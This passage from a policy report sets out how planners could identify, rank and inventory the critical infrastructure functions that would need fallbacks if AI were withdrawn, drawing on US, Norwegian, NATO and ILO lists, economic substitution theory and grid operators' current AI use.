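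These measures would not work equally well if AI were withdrawn. A parallel service might use the same model as the original and stop on the same day. Hardening keeps attackers out but would not counter an order to switch the model off. A stand-alone analogue service, such as a float switch on a pump, would keep working. However, advisers told CISA (2024) that continuity planning, including analogue measures, often requires long-term work within companies, and that before 2027 the agency should concentrate on what it could implement quickly.

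The plan must also list the materials and goods that vital functions depend on, recommend whether to keep strategic reserves of them, and offer guidance on which employees should keep working if travel is restricted. A fallback planner could use all three, especially the last, because someone has to identify the water operators, dispatchers and bank clerks who would replace the AI.

The president was supposed to submit the plan by January 2023. Harvey and Montgomery write that the White House took a year to assign the job to CISA, which had very little money for it, and then spent seven months reviewing the result. In August 2023 Congress received a 29-page report instead of a plan. According to The Record's *Lawmaker slams White House refusal to create plan for economy*, the report argued that existing policies already met the law's requirements and that a separate plan could "create confusion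 and duplicate existing response and recovery mechanisms".

The worry about duplication is reasonable. The United States already has several overlapping lists of functions, and an operator with two emergency plans may lose time working out which one applies. Harvey and Montgomery, among the report's sharpest critics, call its analysis of existing frameworks "thoughtful and measured" and agree that the government seems to have many of the emergency powers it would need. But they point out that the report first concludes that existing plans are enough and later recommends more analysis of whether they are. In their view, the existing plans concentrate on saving lives and are "effectively silent on how to restore the economy".

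The Record later reported that members of both parties objected. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, called the response "scary". But he and Tom Fanning, who chaired CISA's advisory committee, blamed the White House rather than the agency. Fanning complained that government and industry had not agreed in advance who would be responsible for what, and would have to work it out by telephone during a disaster.

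Harvey and Montgomery give an example from October 2012, when Superstorm Sandy reached New York. The New York Stock Exchange could either close or switch to electronic-only trading, a system it had not tested. It closed for two days because nobody was confident enough to use the alternative.

The law requires a new submission at least every three years, so one was due in 2026, counting from either the original deadline or the August report. No such plan appears to be public. The June 2026 resilience strategy promises continuity of the economy but does not identify the functions, goods or workers that the law requires. Companies have begun to organise on their own. The main aim of a new industry coalition, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, according to Geller (2026) in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US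 critical infrastructure protection*.

### Deriving functions from needs

Norwegian planners began with people rather than infrastructure. DSB's *Vital functions in society* (2017), from the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection, takes as its starting point an official list of basic needs: "food, water, heat, security and suchlike". It then sorts functions into three categories, according to how their failure would affect those needs:

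- *governability and sovereignty* has two functions, which are governance with crisis management, and defence;
- *security of the population* has five, including health care, emergency services, and law and order;
- *societal functionality* has seven, including power, water and sanitation, financial services and transport.

DSB divides these 14 functions into 40 capabilities and describes, in a sentence for each, what society must be able to do at all times.

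A function qualifies for the list only if losing it for seven days would endanger the population. In a fallback plan, this means its maximum tolerable downtime is seven days or less. DSB also assumes that emergencies will happen during those seven days. Without that assumption, the fire service might not qualify, because a town could easily go a week without a fire.

The capability descriptions come close to the output levels that a fallback plan needs, but they are uneven. For food, the population must have "an approximately normal diet", even under severe strain. DSB suggests that one sign of success would be shoppers not stockpiling. For water, the normal standard is to meet all demand from homes and industry. Under the emergency standard, authorities must be able to guarantee a minimum quantity whatever happens, though people may have to boil the water. DSB leaves the size of that minimum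 to the responsible authorities.

The standard for electricity is to meet demand, with rationing in a long outage so that vital functions get what they need. For payments, people must have access to the "necessary means of payment", and for communications, they must have access to services. None of the five standards includes a number.

Taken literally, these levels would leave a family with nearly normal food but only an emergency ration of water to cook it with. DSB probably did not mean that food matters more than water. Its water standard describes what to do once the normal supply has failed, but its food standard does not. A fallback plan needs a standard for what to do after such a failure for every function, because the plan starts when normal service ends. DSB did not assess whether Norway could meet any of these levels, and it left out situations such as war that demand far more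 than normal capability.

The Norwegian government has kept the 14 functions and the seven-day test. Its white paper, *Norwegian civil society equipped to deal with crisis and war*, also proposes a law that would require important organisations to assess their risks and prepare for emergencies. The law would build on two European Union directives, one on the resilience of critical entities and one on cybersecurity. Together they cover energy, drinking water, food, banking and digital infrastructure, and less obvious areas such as postal services and the management of IT services.

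NATO's list is shorter, with seven baseline requirements that its members agreed on in 2016. They cover government, energy, uncontrolled movements of people, food and water, mass casualties, communications and transport. The requirements are meant to support what CIMIC-COE, a centre for civil-military cooperation, describes as three core tasks: continuity of government, essential services to the population, and civil support to the military.

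NATO's *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026) announced the first publication of the alliance's seven resilience requirements on 17 September. *Amid worldwide doomsday prepping, NATO publicly shared its resilience requirements* (Pringle, 2026) reported that the updated version tells members to prepare for a "sustained crisis" and to arrange supplies of blood and medicines. The emphasis on a long crisis is useful for planning for a withdrawal of AI. But a list of functions based only on the seven requirements would omit payments, and people who can't pay for food may not get any.

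### Comparing the lists

The next table shows what each method gives for five services. The entries for assets are illustrative, because the government classifies its current list.

| Service | Assets | National Critical Functions | Distribution mechanisms in the 2021 law | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Power stations, substations | Generate, transmit and distribute electricity | Bulk power and transmission | Sufficient electricity for end users |
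| Water | Dams, treatment plants | Supply water; manage wastewater | None named | Sufficient drinking water, with an emergency minimum |
| Food | Warehouses, ports | Agricultural products; food products; supply chains | Trade and distribution of food | An approximately normal diet |
| Payments | Processing centres | Payment, clearing and settlement; banking | Wholesale payments | Secure transactions and access to means of payment |
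| Communications | Exchanges, cables | Eight functions, mostly divided by technology | Networks, data hosting and cloud services | Access to services, restored quickly after a failure |

Norway's method is the best starting point for planning for a withdrawal of AI, because a function derived from a need stays on the list when AI takes over the work. Norway also states what each function must achieve, though in vague terms. The American entries only name activities, so someone else must decide how much each must deliver.

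The seven-day test is too short for a withdrawal that lasts months, because training and making spare parts can't wait that long. CISA's list is better here because it includes education and training, equipment manufacturing, and research and development. A planner could apply the Norwegian test at both seven days and the length of the withdrawal in the plan, then check the results against CISA's 55 functions for anything missing. Asset lists are more useful later, when the planner knows which functions to protect and needs to find the plants that provide them.

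The longer test will admit more functions, perhaps too many, because almost anything might qualify over a year. The list could then swell as the National Asset Database did. To limit this, the planner can write down, for each addition, which need would go unmet without it and roughly when. This would exclude entries such as a petting zoo, for which nobody could name such a need. The entry for training pump operators might say that without it, safe water fails after about four months, which a water engineer could check.

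### What the lists leave out

None of these lists has a separate entry for maintaining a plant's software. CISA's list includes IT products and services, and the European directives cover the management of IT services, but these headings describe an industry and don't establish that a water utility needs someone who can repair its pump controller. Suppose an AI coding assistant wrote the controller's code and has fixed its faults ever since. The controller contains no AI, so it would keep working if AI were withdrawn, and an inspector might well approve it as a fallback. But the first serious fault after the withdrawal could stop the pumps, because nobody at the utility would understand the code. The planner should add maintenance of essential software as a separate candidate function.

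Logistics decisions are also easy to miss. DSB calls logistics central to food supply, and CISA has entries for road transport and supply chains. But a supermarket chain with full warehouses, working lorries and open roads can still have empty shelves if it loses the AI model that decided what each shop needed and which lorry would take it there. The planner should list these decisions as a candidate function, separate from driving.

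The AI provider may not appear either, even if hundreds of waterworks depend on it. The most likely place for it is a list of companies that a 2024 presidential memorandum required CISA to draw up. The list was to name organisations that own, operate "or otherwise control" critical infrastructure and whose failure could have cascading national effects. An AI company might qualify if running a plant's model counts as controlling the plant. Listing the company would help the government see how many functions depend on it, but each of those functions would still need its own fallback.

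The last omission is harder to fix by adding rows, because officials drew up these lists by considering how society normally works, and a fallback may depend on things that hardly matter in normal times. DSB observes that cash matters little in transactions between Norwegian businesses, though it may work in an emergency. In Puerto Rico, cash became essential within days of Hurricane Maria in 2017. Harvey and Montgomery describe how the hurricane cut off telecommunications, so people could no longer pay by card. Local banks' orders for cash rose by 700%, and the Federal Reserve had to fly it in. Damaged roads and bridges then kept it from some of the areas that needed it.

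A withdrawal of AI could create the same sort of sudden demand, even though it would not affect the roads themselves. One federal database already lists truck-driving schools because they might become critical in a particular emergency. A long withdrawal would be such an emergency if AI drove most of a country's trucks. After drafting the list, a planner should therefore review it on the assumption that every fallback is already running, and add whatever those fallbacks need. For example, dispatchers who take orders by telephone need working telephones, and shops that accept only cash need someone to deliver coins.

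## Ranking the candidates and deciding which stay on the list

A candidate list can easily reach fifty functions, and most governments would not pay for a tested fallback for every one. Five tests can shorten the list. They are easiest to apply in this order because the early ones need little analysis and remove many candidates.

1. *Speed*: how soon does an interruption cause serious harm? A city without drinking water is in trouble within a day or two. A city that stops issuing building permits can carry on for months.
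2. *Reach*: how many people does the harm affect? The planner should count everyone who would lose the function at the same time, so 500 small waterworks that share one AI model count as one large case.
3. *Substitutes*: can people get what they need another way? Cash can replace cards in many shops, for example. A substitute counts only if it would survive the same withdrawal.
4. *Dependants*: how many other functions would stop too? Few people want diesel for its own sake, but ambulances and food lorries can't run without it.
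5. *Reversibility*: can anyone undo the harm afterwards? A bank can refund a customer, but a patient who dies because an emergency call failed is gone.

A function that ranks low on speed, reach or substitutes can still belong on the list because other functions depend on it. The planner therefore has to go through the list twice, first to remove functions and then to restore some.

### The federal sorting procedure

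US federal agencies already sort their own work in much this way. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which also contains the 12-hour and 30-day rule, sets out the steps. An agency lists its major functions, describes each one plainly, and records the law that requires it and what it delivers. It then drops every function that can wait until after an emergency. The rest are its "mission essential functions", which it cannot defer past their maximum tolerable downtime without serious damage to its mission. The agency's leaders check the result.

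A function then moves into a higher class if the agency must perform it continuously to support one of eight National Essential Functions, which include defending the country, stabilising the economy and providing for health and safety. The agency has to state what would happen if the function failed, how long an interruption would be tolerable and what the function depends on. An interagency board reviews the case, and a national coordinator makes the final decision. Some agencies have no functions in the higher class.

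The water utility could do the same in an afternoon. It would list pumping, chlorination, water testing, meter reading, new connections and the customer newsletter. New connections can wait, and so can meter reading, because the utility can estimate bills. Pumping, chlorination and testing stay on the list. The utility might then rank the supply to the hospital and the power station higher, because functions outside the utility depend on it.

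FEMA does not class supporting work, such as keeping computers running, as an essential function, even when an essential function would fail without it. Agencies must still record that work and give it a maximum tolerable downtime. This part of the procedure needs adjusting for AI because, in a national plan, a different company often does the supporting work and may not know that anyone depends on it. It is safer to give such work its own row.

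The other adjustment is to rank the candidates by expected impact alone at this stage. FEMA suggests a risk score that multiplies the likelihood of an event by the function's vulnerability and the expected impact. In a general withdrawal of AI, the likelihood is the same for every function, so it can't affect their order. Vulnerability depends on how heavily each function uses AI, which the planner doesn't know yet.

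### Why a sector's share of GDP misleads

It would be much quicker to rank functions by their economic size, and there is a respectable theory for doing so. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one sector's productivity affects total output in proportion to the sector's sales:

change in output ≈ (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the sector's productivity

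In symbols, d log Y = λ × d log A, where Y is total output, A is the sector's productivity and λ is its sales divided by GDP. If a sector's sales equal 4% of GDP and its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by about 0.4%. This result doesn't depend on who buys from the sector or whether they could switch to something else.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, show that Hulten's theorem, which implies that equal shocks to producers with equal sales do equal damage, is only a first approximation. It can fail badly when the shock is large and the input is hard to replace. They compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which has sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. Shoppers can go to another supermarket if Walmart closes, but a factory can't operate without power.

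This is because the sector's share doesn't stay at 4%. As a hard-to-replace input becomes scarce, buyers bid up its price, so its share rises and each further unit lost does more damage than the one before. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for this in the oil shocks of the 1970s, using the observed rise in crude oil's share of the economy, their estimate of the damage to world output rose from 0.23% to 0.61%.

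Economists measure how easily users can replace an input by its *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0, producers follow a fixed recipe. At σ = 1, they can switch fairly freely. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), in *What if?*, a study of Germany without Russian energy, use a production function in which σ stays constant. Suppose an input normally has a share s, its supply falls to a fraction q of normal, and the supply of everything else stays the same. Their function then reduces to:

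output = [s × q^(−r) + (1 − s)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

If an input has a 4% share, its supply halves, and σ is 0.2, then r is 4 and q^(−r) is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The bracket is 0.04 × 16 + 0.96 = 1.6. The fourth root of 1.6 is about 1.125, so output is 1 ÷ 1.125, or 89% of normal. The table gives the loss for other elasticities. At σ = 1 and σ = 0, the formula's limiting forms apply.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls 10% | Output lost if supply halves |
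|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 0.04 | 1.6% | 43% |
| 0 (no substitution) | 10% | 50% |

For a 10% shortage, the top three rows are nearly the same. Someone who had seen only small shortages could conclude that the sector's share was a good guide, and would discover the mistake only in a large one. The same mistake is easy to make about AI, because a utility may spend a tiny part of its budget on a model it can't run the pumps without.

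Most estimated elasticities for energy are towards the low end. Bachmann and colleagues cite average estimates for natural gas of about 0.18 within a year and 0.68 over longer periods. For heating oil, the short-run figure is about 0.02. These estimates concern adjustment over months, but users can change much less in the first hours of a withdrawal without notice.

Two later papers also identify slow adjustment as the cause. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) treats Hulten's theorem as a long-run result that applies once the economy has settled into a new equilibrium. In the model of *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), firms have already agreed trades and prices when a shock hits, and one sector's failure can then cause larger losses than the theorem predicts. The paper cites losses from the pandemic and recent wars as support but calls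 this evidence anecdotal.

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a useful check on the more pessimistic rows of the table. In March 2022, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that losing Russian energy would reduce the country's GDP by 0.5% to 3%. Russia largely stopped its pipeline gas that summer. Over the following four quarters, a forecast from that spring was 1.9% higher than actual GDP, and the gap had reached 3% after a year. Bachmann and colleagues regard this as an upper bound on the effect of losing the gas, since other things may also have lowered GDP. The economist François Geerolf argues in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo* that their March 2022 estimates were scientifically problematic and strongly biased towards small effects.

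The outcome fits the forecast, but the test was milder than the model's harshest scenario, which assumed a 30% fall in gas consumption. The actual fall was about 20%. German firms also had months to adapt and could import energy-intensive goods, whereas a city can't import tap water on the day its pumps stop. The German experience is therefore a good reason to doubt a chemical company that predicts national ruin, but a much weaker reason to doubt a water engineer who predicts disaster.

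Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within a sector can usually replace one another, but whole sectors usually can't. If one supermarket chain loses its AI, the damage is less than its sales would suggest, because customers go elsewhere. If every chain loses its AI, the damage may be far greater than the sum of the separate losses. A planner should therefore rank functions for the withdrawal chosen earlier, such as the loss of all frontier models, and expect a different order if that choice changes.

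### Which inputs industries cannot do without

For *In and out of lockdown* (2021), a study prompted by the pandemic, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues asked analysts at the research firm IHS Markit how 55 industries depend on one another. For each pair, the analysts judged whether one industry could continue production if the other's output was unavailable for two months, assuming firms held no stocks. They rated the input as critical in only about 15% of cases.

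The next table compares these ratings with each industry's share of British output.

| Industry | Share of UK gross output | Industries that rated it critical |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | 3.2% | 31 |
| Land transport | 2.0% | 28 |
| Telecommunications | 1.6% | 26 |
| Water | 0.2% | 19 |
| Sewage | 0.2% | 18 |
| IT | 2.3% | 16 |
| Finance | 4.3% | 10 |
| Advertising | 0.6% | 1 |
| Health | 7.0% | 1 |
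| Real estate | 7.8% | 1 |

Advertising is three times the size of the water industry, but only one industry needs it, while 19 need water. Finance is harder to judge because ten industries can't do without it and it was rated important but not essential for another 19.

Health ranks low in the survey because hardly any factory needs a hospital to keep producing, but people would die without one. The survey measures only how much industries depend on each input, so a planner who used it for the whole ranking would protect steelworks before emergency wards. The evidence is also weak, because for nearly every industry only one analyst rated the inputs. And the analysts answered in 2020, before many firms relied much on AI.

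Still, the ratings passed a fairly demanding test. Pichler and colleagues put them into a model of the British economy and published a forecast in May 2020, early in the lockdown. They predicted that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019, and the official estimate was 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions was 16.6%. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because the forecast also depended on the size of the assumed shocks, and the model did badly on some industries, such as air transport.

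When the model treated every input as indispensable, it predicted that severe shocks would cause an almost complete collapse of the economy, which did not happen. Steelmakers, for example, buy restaurant meals, probably for their canteens and clients. If every purchase in the accounts were essential, they would stop making steel when restaurants closed. This result is more useful for a planner because it shows that anyone who accepts every purchase as a dependency will end up protecting the whole economy.

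Counting dependants is only a rough guide, even when the dependencies are real. Pichler and colleagues found that standard measures of an industry's links to others only partly predicted how a shock would spread. Some functions also depend on each other in loops, which a count misses.

### The labour-law test

Governments have already had to decide which services are essential in order to limit strikes. *The right to strike* (2023), a chapter in the case file of the International Court of Justice, explains that a strike in an essential service inevitably affects third parties, who may feel that they are the victims of someone else's dispute. A water utility's customers would be in the same position if a regulator had a dispute with the utility's AI provider.

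The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, counts a service as essential in the strict sense only if interrupting it would endanger the life, personal safety or health of all or part of the population. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association applies this test to complaints. Governments, employers and workers are all represented on the committee, so no single side controls the list. The ILO says services such as hospitals, electricity and water supply may qualify. The committee has generally left out banking, transport and fuel distribution, however much a strike in them might cost.

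For services outside the strict category, the ILO lets authorities require a *minimum service* if a long or widespread strike could endanger normal living conditions, or if a public service is of fundamental importance. Some staff keep working to meet users' basic needs while the strike continues. The committee also accepts that a service can become essential if a strike lasts long enough.

This separation is worth copying because having two categories lets a planner keep payments on the list while requiring less from their fallback. With only one category, the planner must either leave payments unprotected or give them the same priority as hospitals. How much a fallback must deliver is a separate decision and shouldn't affect whether the function is on the list.

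The law behind these tests has been disputed for years, because employers' organisations questioned whether the ILO's main convention on the subject protects strikes at all. The labour lawyer Tonia Novitz defends the ILO's standards as clear and proportionate, and credits the bargaining between governments, employers and workers that produced them. On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised by ten votes to four that the convention does protect the right to strike (Pradhan 2026, *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*). The court was asked about the right itself, so its opinion did not settle which services are essential.

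Labour law can help a planner decide what to protect, but a minimum service that works in a strike might be impossible without AI. During a strike, an employer and a union can agree to send back some of the people who can run the plant, whereas after AI is withdrawn there may be no such people.

### Scoring eleven functions

The table below applies the five tests to eleven functions. A higher score means a stronger case for a fallback. The scores describe a national loss of the function itself, and the report considers later whether a withdrawal of AI would cause that loss.

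For speed, 2 means serious harm within three days, 1 means within thirty days, and 0 means later or never. For reach, 2 means most of the country, 1 means a large minority, and 0 means few people. For substitutes, 2 means none for most users, 1 means a partial one, and 0 means an adequate one. For reversibility, 2 means deaths or lasting damage are likely, 1 means repair is slow or costly, and 0 means later work or money undoes the harm.

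The scores for dependants mostly come from the survey by Pichler and colleagues. A function scores 2 if its nearest matching industry was rated critical to at least 15 industries, 1 for 5 to 14, and 0 for fewer. Payroll and fraud screening have no good match, so their scores for dependants are rough judgements, as are all the scores in the other columns.

| Function | Speed | Reach | Substitutes | Dependants | Reversibility | Result |
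|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Drinking water | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Sewage | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Telephone and data networks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Keep |
| Cloud hosting | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Keep in part |
| Food distribution | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| Fuel distribution | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Keep |
| Card payments | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Keep |
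| Fraud screening | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Keep with payments |
| Payroll | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Drop |
| Advertising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Drop |

A function that scores zero for speed, reach or substitutes comes off the list, unless another function on the list can't run without it. The planner then ranks the remaining functions by speed and uses reversibility to break ties. Payroll and fraud screening both total 4 but need different treatment, so ranking by total score would be simpler but wouldn't separate them.

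Nearly every household depends on wages, but an employer that loses its payroll AI can repeat last month's payments and correct them later. This works badly for new staff and people with irregular hours, and it requires a working payment system. If the AI were withdrawn permanently, the employer would have time to install ordinary payroll software.

Fraud screening has no easy fallback, because simple rules mean more fraud or more delay. It is needed almost entirely for payments, so it belongs on the list only as a supporting input to them. The payments plan should state how much fraud and how much delay the bank will accept.

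Cloud hosting ranks above food in the table, which looks wrong. The row combines urgent and non-urgent uses, since the same data centre may hold hospital records, pump controls and holiday photographs. The planner should split the row and protect the hosting that other listed functions use. A cloud company will probably resist, because it may not know which of its customers run waterworks.

Sewage attracts less attention than drinking water but gets the same scores, because water that enters a home has to leave it, and sewage that backs up into streets or rivers can make people ill. Ranking by sales would put both near the bottom of the list.

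A supporting input such as fuel can be more urgent than its own score suggests. Depots and filling stations hold stocks, so most drivers could manage for several days. But if a hospital's generator has only two days of diesel, deliveries there must resume within two days. The deadline for restoring a supporting input is the deadline of the functions that need it, plus the time their stocks last. The ILO committee's exclusion of fuel is reasonable for a short strike, when those stocks last, but less so for an open-ended withdrawal of AI.

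Advertising probably doesn't need its own place on the list, though it pays for news sites and search engines that people would miss in a crisis. If access to news is what matters, the planner should list news and then ask whether a publisher could keep going for a month without selling advertisements. Most could probably borrow or get help for that long.

### How lists grow, and how to keep them short

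The people who know most about a function usually have an interest in where it ranks. Companies will want to be on the list if the government will pay for fallbacks or give listed firms priority for scarce fuel, and will want to be left off if they must pay themselves, as under Montana's first draft. A planner should expect some to overstate a function's importance and others to understate it, and should find out who pays before weighing the evidence.

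The German gas debate is an unusually well-documented case of the first kind. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to knowingly destroy its entire economy. The chief economist of the Federation of German Industries spoke of up to four million lost jobs. One lobby-funded study predicted that GDP would fall by almost 13%. After the gas stopped, employment kept growing, though more slowly, and unemployment had risen by about 350,000 by the end of 2023. Bachmann and colleagues, who argued the other side, say that the studies far from the mainstream came mostly from industry and union lobby groups. Ministers made similar predictions, so lobbying is not the whole explanation.

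Lists also grow without lobbying, because categories are broad. Under Britain's lockdown rules, food shops and pharmacies stayed open, but so did newsagents, homeware stores and bicycle shops. Pichler and colleagues calculated that about 71% of retailing by turnover counted as essential. Other researchers had translated Italy's list into American industry categories, treating an American industry as essential if it matched even one essential Italian industry. Pichler and colleagues think this probably made the list longer. The remedy is to divide a broad function before ranking it, so that pharmacies can be listed without bicycle shops.

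A time test such as Norway's seven-day limit guards well against inflated claims if anyone who proposes a function must cite a past interruption that caused serious harm within that time. There is plenty of evidence from the pandemic. Britain closed most restaurants for weeks, so the restaurant trade would find it hard to argue that closing restaurants seriously harms people within seven days. However, the evidence has to match the case being considered, and during those closures people could still buy food from shops.

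If the list is capped at 15 functions, adding one to a full list means removing another, so whoever defends the function at risk will examine the case for the new one. A cap might have kept petting zoos out of the National Asset Database. But any particular number is arbitrary, and a sixteenth function could be one that people die without. Applicants can also get around a cap by merging their functions into one entry as broad as CISA's "Maintain Supply Chains". FEMA also lets agencies bundle functions, but it requires a risk assessment of the bundle as well as of each part.

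Capping the resources for fallbacks is better than capping the number of functions on the list. A government could decide how many people it will pay to stay in practice at running things without AI, and have applicants compete for them. An applicant would then gain nothing by bundling several functions into one entry, because the broader function would need more people. The government should still apply the time test first, because setting a budget doesn't determine which functions should get the money.

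FEMA has agencies review their essential functions every two years, which may be too slow where AI is spreading quickly. A substitute that was good last year may now run on the same AI model as the function it is meant to replace. Removing a function from the list calls for more caution than adding one. Putting it back is quick, but if the utility has let its trained operators go in the meantime, replacing them could take months.

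## Finding where each function depends on AI

The ranking shows how much harm losing a function would do, but not whether withdrawing AI would cause that loss. One water utility may use AI only to draft letters, while another with the same score can't dose chlorine without it. A planner has to check the work task by task to tell them apart.

### Going through one function step by step

US federal agencies identify what each function depends on with a *business process analysis*, which FEMA divides into eleven steps. The people who perform a function first record what it must produce, who directs it, who does the work, and what equipment, data, sites and outside help they need. They then describe how they do the work, budget for at least 30 days of work after a disruption, and check the record. None of the steps is about AI, so the planner should also ask at each step whether AI does any of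 the work or anyone needs AI to do it.

The table shows invented answers from the water utility.

| Step | Ordinary entry | What the AI question reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Enough water, with chlorine inside the legal range | AI also writes the daily safety report for the regulator |
| Leaders | The duty manager can order manual control | The manager sees only the alarms that AI has selected |
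| Staff | Two licensed operators per shift | Neither has set a chlorine dose by hand for three years |
| Equipment and systems | Pumps, valves, controllers | AI sets pump times and doses, and a new controller came with its own model |
| Data | Tank levels, chlorine readings | Two sensors have failed, and AI estimates their readings |
| Sites | Treatment works, four pumping stations | Three stations have no staff because AI monitors them |
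| Supporting activities | Software maintenance | An AI assistant repairs the controller's code |
| Outside dependencies | Chlorine deliveries, electricity, telephones | The chlorine supplier plans its deliveries with AI |

The failed sensors are easy to overlook because the control screen still shows a number for each one. If the utility switched to its basic controller, those numbers would disappear, and the controller might not be able to run the plant without them. Replacing the two sensors is cheap only if someone finds the problem before the withdrawal.

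FEMA has staff describe how they do the work and record when they need each input and whether the function can tolerate lower output for a time. This separates urgent uses of AI from the rest. The utility needs a chlorine dose every few minutes but a demand forecast perhaps once a day, so if it lost the forecast at noon, it could have until the next morning to replace it. The people who run the plant should do the final check, since managers may not know that a manual procedure no longer works.

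The planner should then repeat the analysis for the fallback, which depends on different things. Hand tests need chemicals and someone to collect samples, and staffing the three unattended pumping stations requires vehicles and telephones. If the fallback depends on AI that the planned withdrawal would remove, it won't work.

### Four kinds of dependence

The entries in the table fall into four kinds:

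- *Control*: AI operates the process itself, such as by setting the chlorine dose.
- *Advice*: AI makes a recommendation, and a person decides.
- *Supplier use*: a supplier or contractor uses AI to provide something the function needs.
- *Lost skill*: people no longer learn or practise a task because AI does it.

Control is the easiest to find because the AI has to send commands to something. An engineer can list every program that can change a pump's speed or open a valve, then find out how each one works. But CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 with partners from six other countries, warns that some industrial control devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A utility could acquire AI just by replacing a worn-out controller. CISA advises operators to make vendors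 disclose AI features, list the software components and say where the models run.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* sorts vendors' grid software into four grades. A system is traditional if there is no evidence of AI, emerging if AI is planned or in development, hybrid if the AI comes from an outside platform, and native if AI is part of the core. A utility could ask for the grade before buying. A native system is probably the hardest to keep using after AI is withdrawn, because it may not work without it.

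When the AI only gives advice, a person appears to be in charge, so the planner has to find out whether that person could decide in time without it. Counting how often operators reject its recommendations helps a little, but an operator who accepts all of them may be checking each one carefully or not at all. Hiding the recommendations from operators for a few shifts, while a supervisor can still see them, would show whether they were checking.

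An operator's inventory usually misses its suppliers' use of AI because it covers only the operator's own systems. A chlorine delivery looks the same whether a dispatcher or an AI model planned the route. FEMA suggests asking outside partners whether they have a continuity plan, but a supplier can truthfully say yes even if its plan covers only events like fires and floods and assumes that its AI still works. It is better to ask whether the supplier could deliver next week if its AI stopped today, and when it last tried delivering without AI. For inputs that run out quickly, the supplier should ask its own suppliers the same questions.

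CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A list of software and equipment won't show this loss, and a staffing chart may not either, because an operator who last set a dose by hand three years ago has the same job title and licence as one who did it yesterday. To detect it, the utility can record when each person last did the task without AI, then watch them do it.

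Training can also fail to reveal dependence on AI. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, wants simulator-based training for operators and competence models for AI-assisted operation. This should help operators work with AI, but they can practice working without it only if the trainer can turn it off in the simulator.

Before the inventory begins, the planner also has to decide what counts as AI, because official definitions differ. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator, classes linear regression, which fits a straight line to past data, as machine learning. CISA classes regression as traditional statistical modelling. A ban on machine learning could therefore cover a simple demand forecast under ERCOT's definition but not under CISA's. CISA's broadest category of AI also includes the fixed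 rules in an ordinary pump controller. The inventory should record each tool's technique and where it runs, so that staff can reclassify the tools when an order comes with its own definition.

### AI on the grid: mostly forecasts and advice

Electricity operators have published useful detail about the AI they use. The analyst firm Verdantix finds in its *Market Insight* that AI is spreading quickly in forecasting, equipment monitoring and planning, but that security, regulatory and operational risks still limit its use in real-time autonomous control.

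ERCOT manages about 90% of the electricity used in Texas and serves more than 27 million customers. In August 2025 it was using machine learning to forecast how much charge the state's batteries would hold and how much power large, flexible customers would use. The tools made forecasts two hours, a day and a week ahead, and updated them every hour. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors behind unusual market prices. Its existing rule-based check was slow and could miss some problems for more than six months. Most other applications in ERCOT's review, including faster calculations of how power flows through the grid, were only possibilities.

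On that evidence, if AI had been withdrawn in 2025, ERCOT would have lost some forecasts but kept control of the grid. The review is more than a year old, however, and some of the limits on AI use it describes could disappear quickly. Few staff were prepared to build machine-learning tools, but newer AI could help them. Security standards also restricted the use of cloud computing, and a change in the standards could remove that limit.

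California's grid operator, CAISO, quickly moved a generative AI platform from pilot to routine use. It was piloting the platform in July 2025 (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025) and had put it into production by 2026 (Khuhro, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*). CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Each night the AI analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions.

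Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, or five eight-hour shifts. Khuhro, whose company sells the platform, does not say how much of that time the AI saves. Before the AI, staff in several departments read each request, gathered past data from different sources and ran the calculations, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. People who did this as recently as 2025 could probably do it again. CAISO could also postpone some planned maintenance for a few weeks, though it would still have to deal with unexpected faults. CAISO now relies on the AI for advice, but if it stopped employing or training enough analysts, it would lose the skill to do the work without AI, even if the software stayed the same.

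Some forecasting tools mainly save money. The trade publication Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that Santee Cooper, a public power and water utility in South Carolina, is adopting Google's AI weather forecasts and plans to have AI agents carry out some multi-step processes. Its finance chief said that an error of one degree can change demand by about 100 megawatts, and that buying emergency power could cost up to $100,000 an hour. Bad forecasts would therefore be expensive, but customers would still have electricity as long as there was power to buy. Santee Cooper previously used conventional weather models and could keep them as a fallback. It declined to say which processes the agents would run, so outsiders can't tell whether those have a fallback too.

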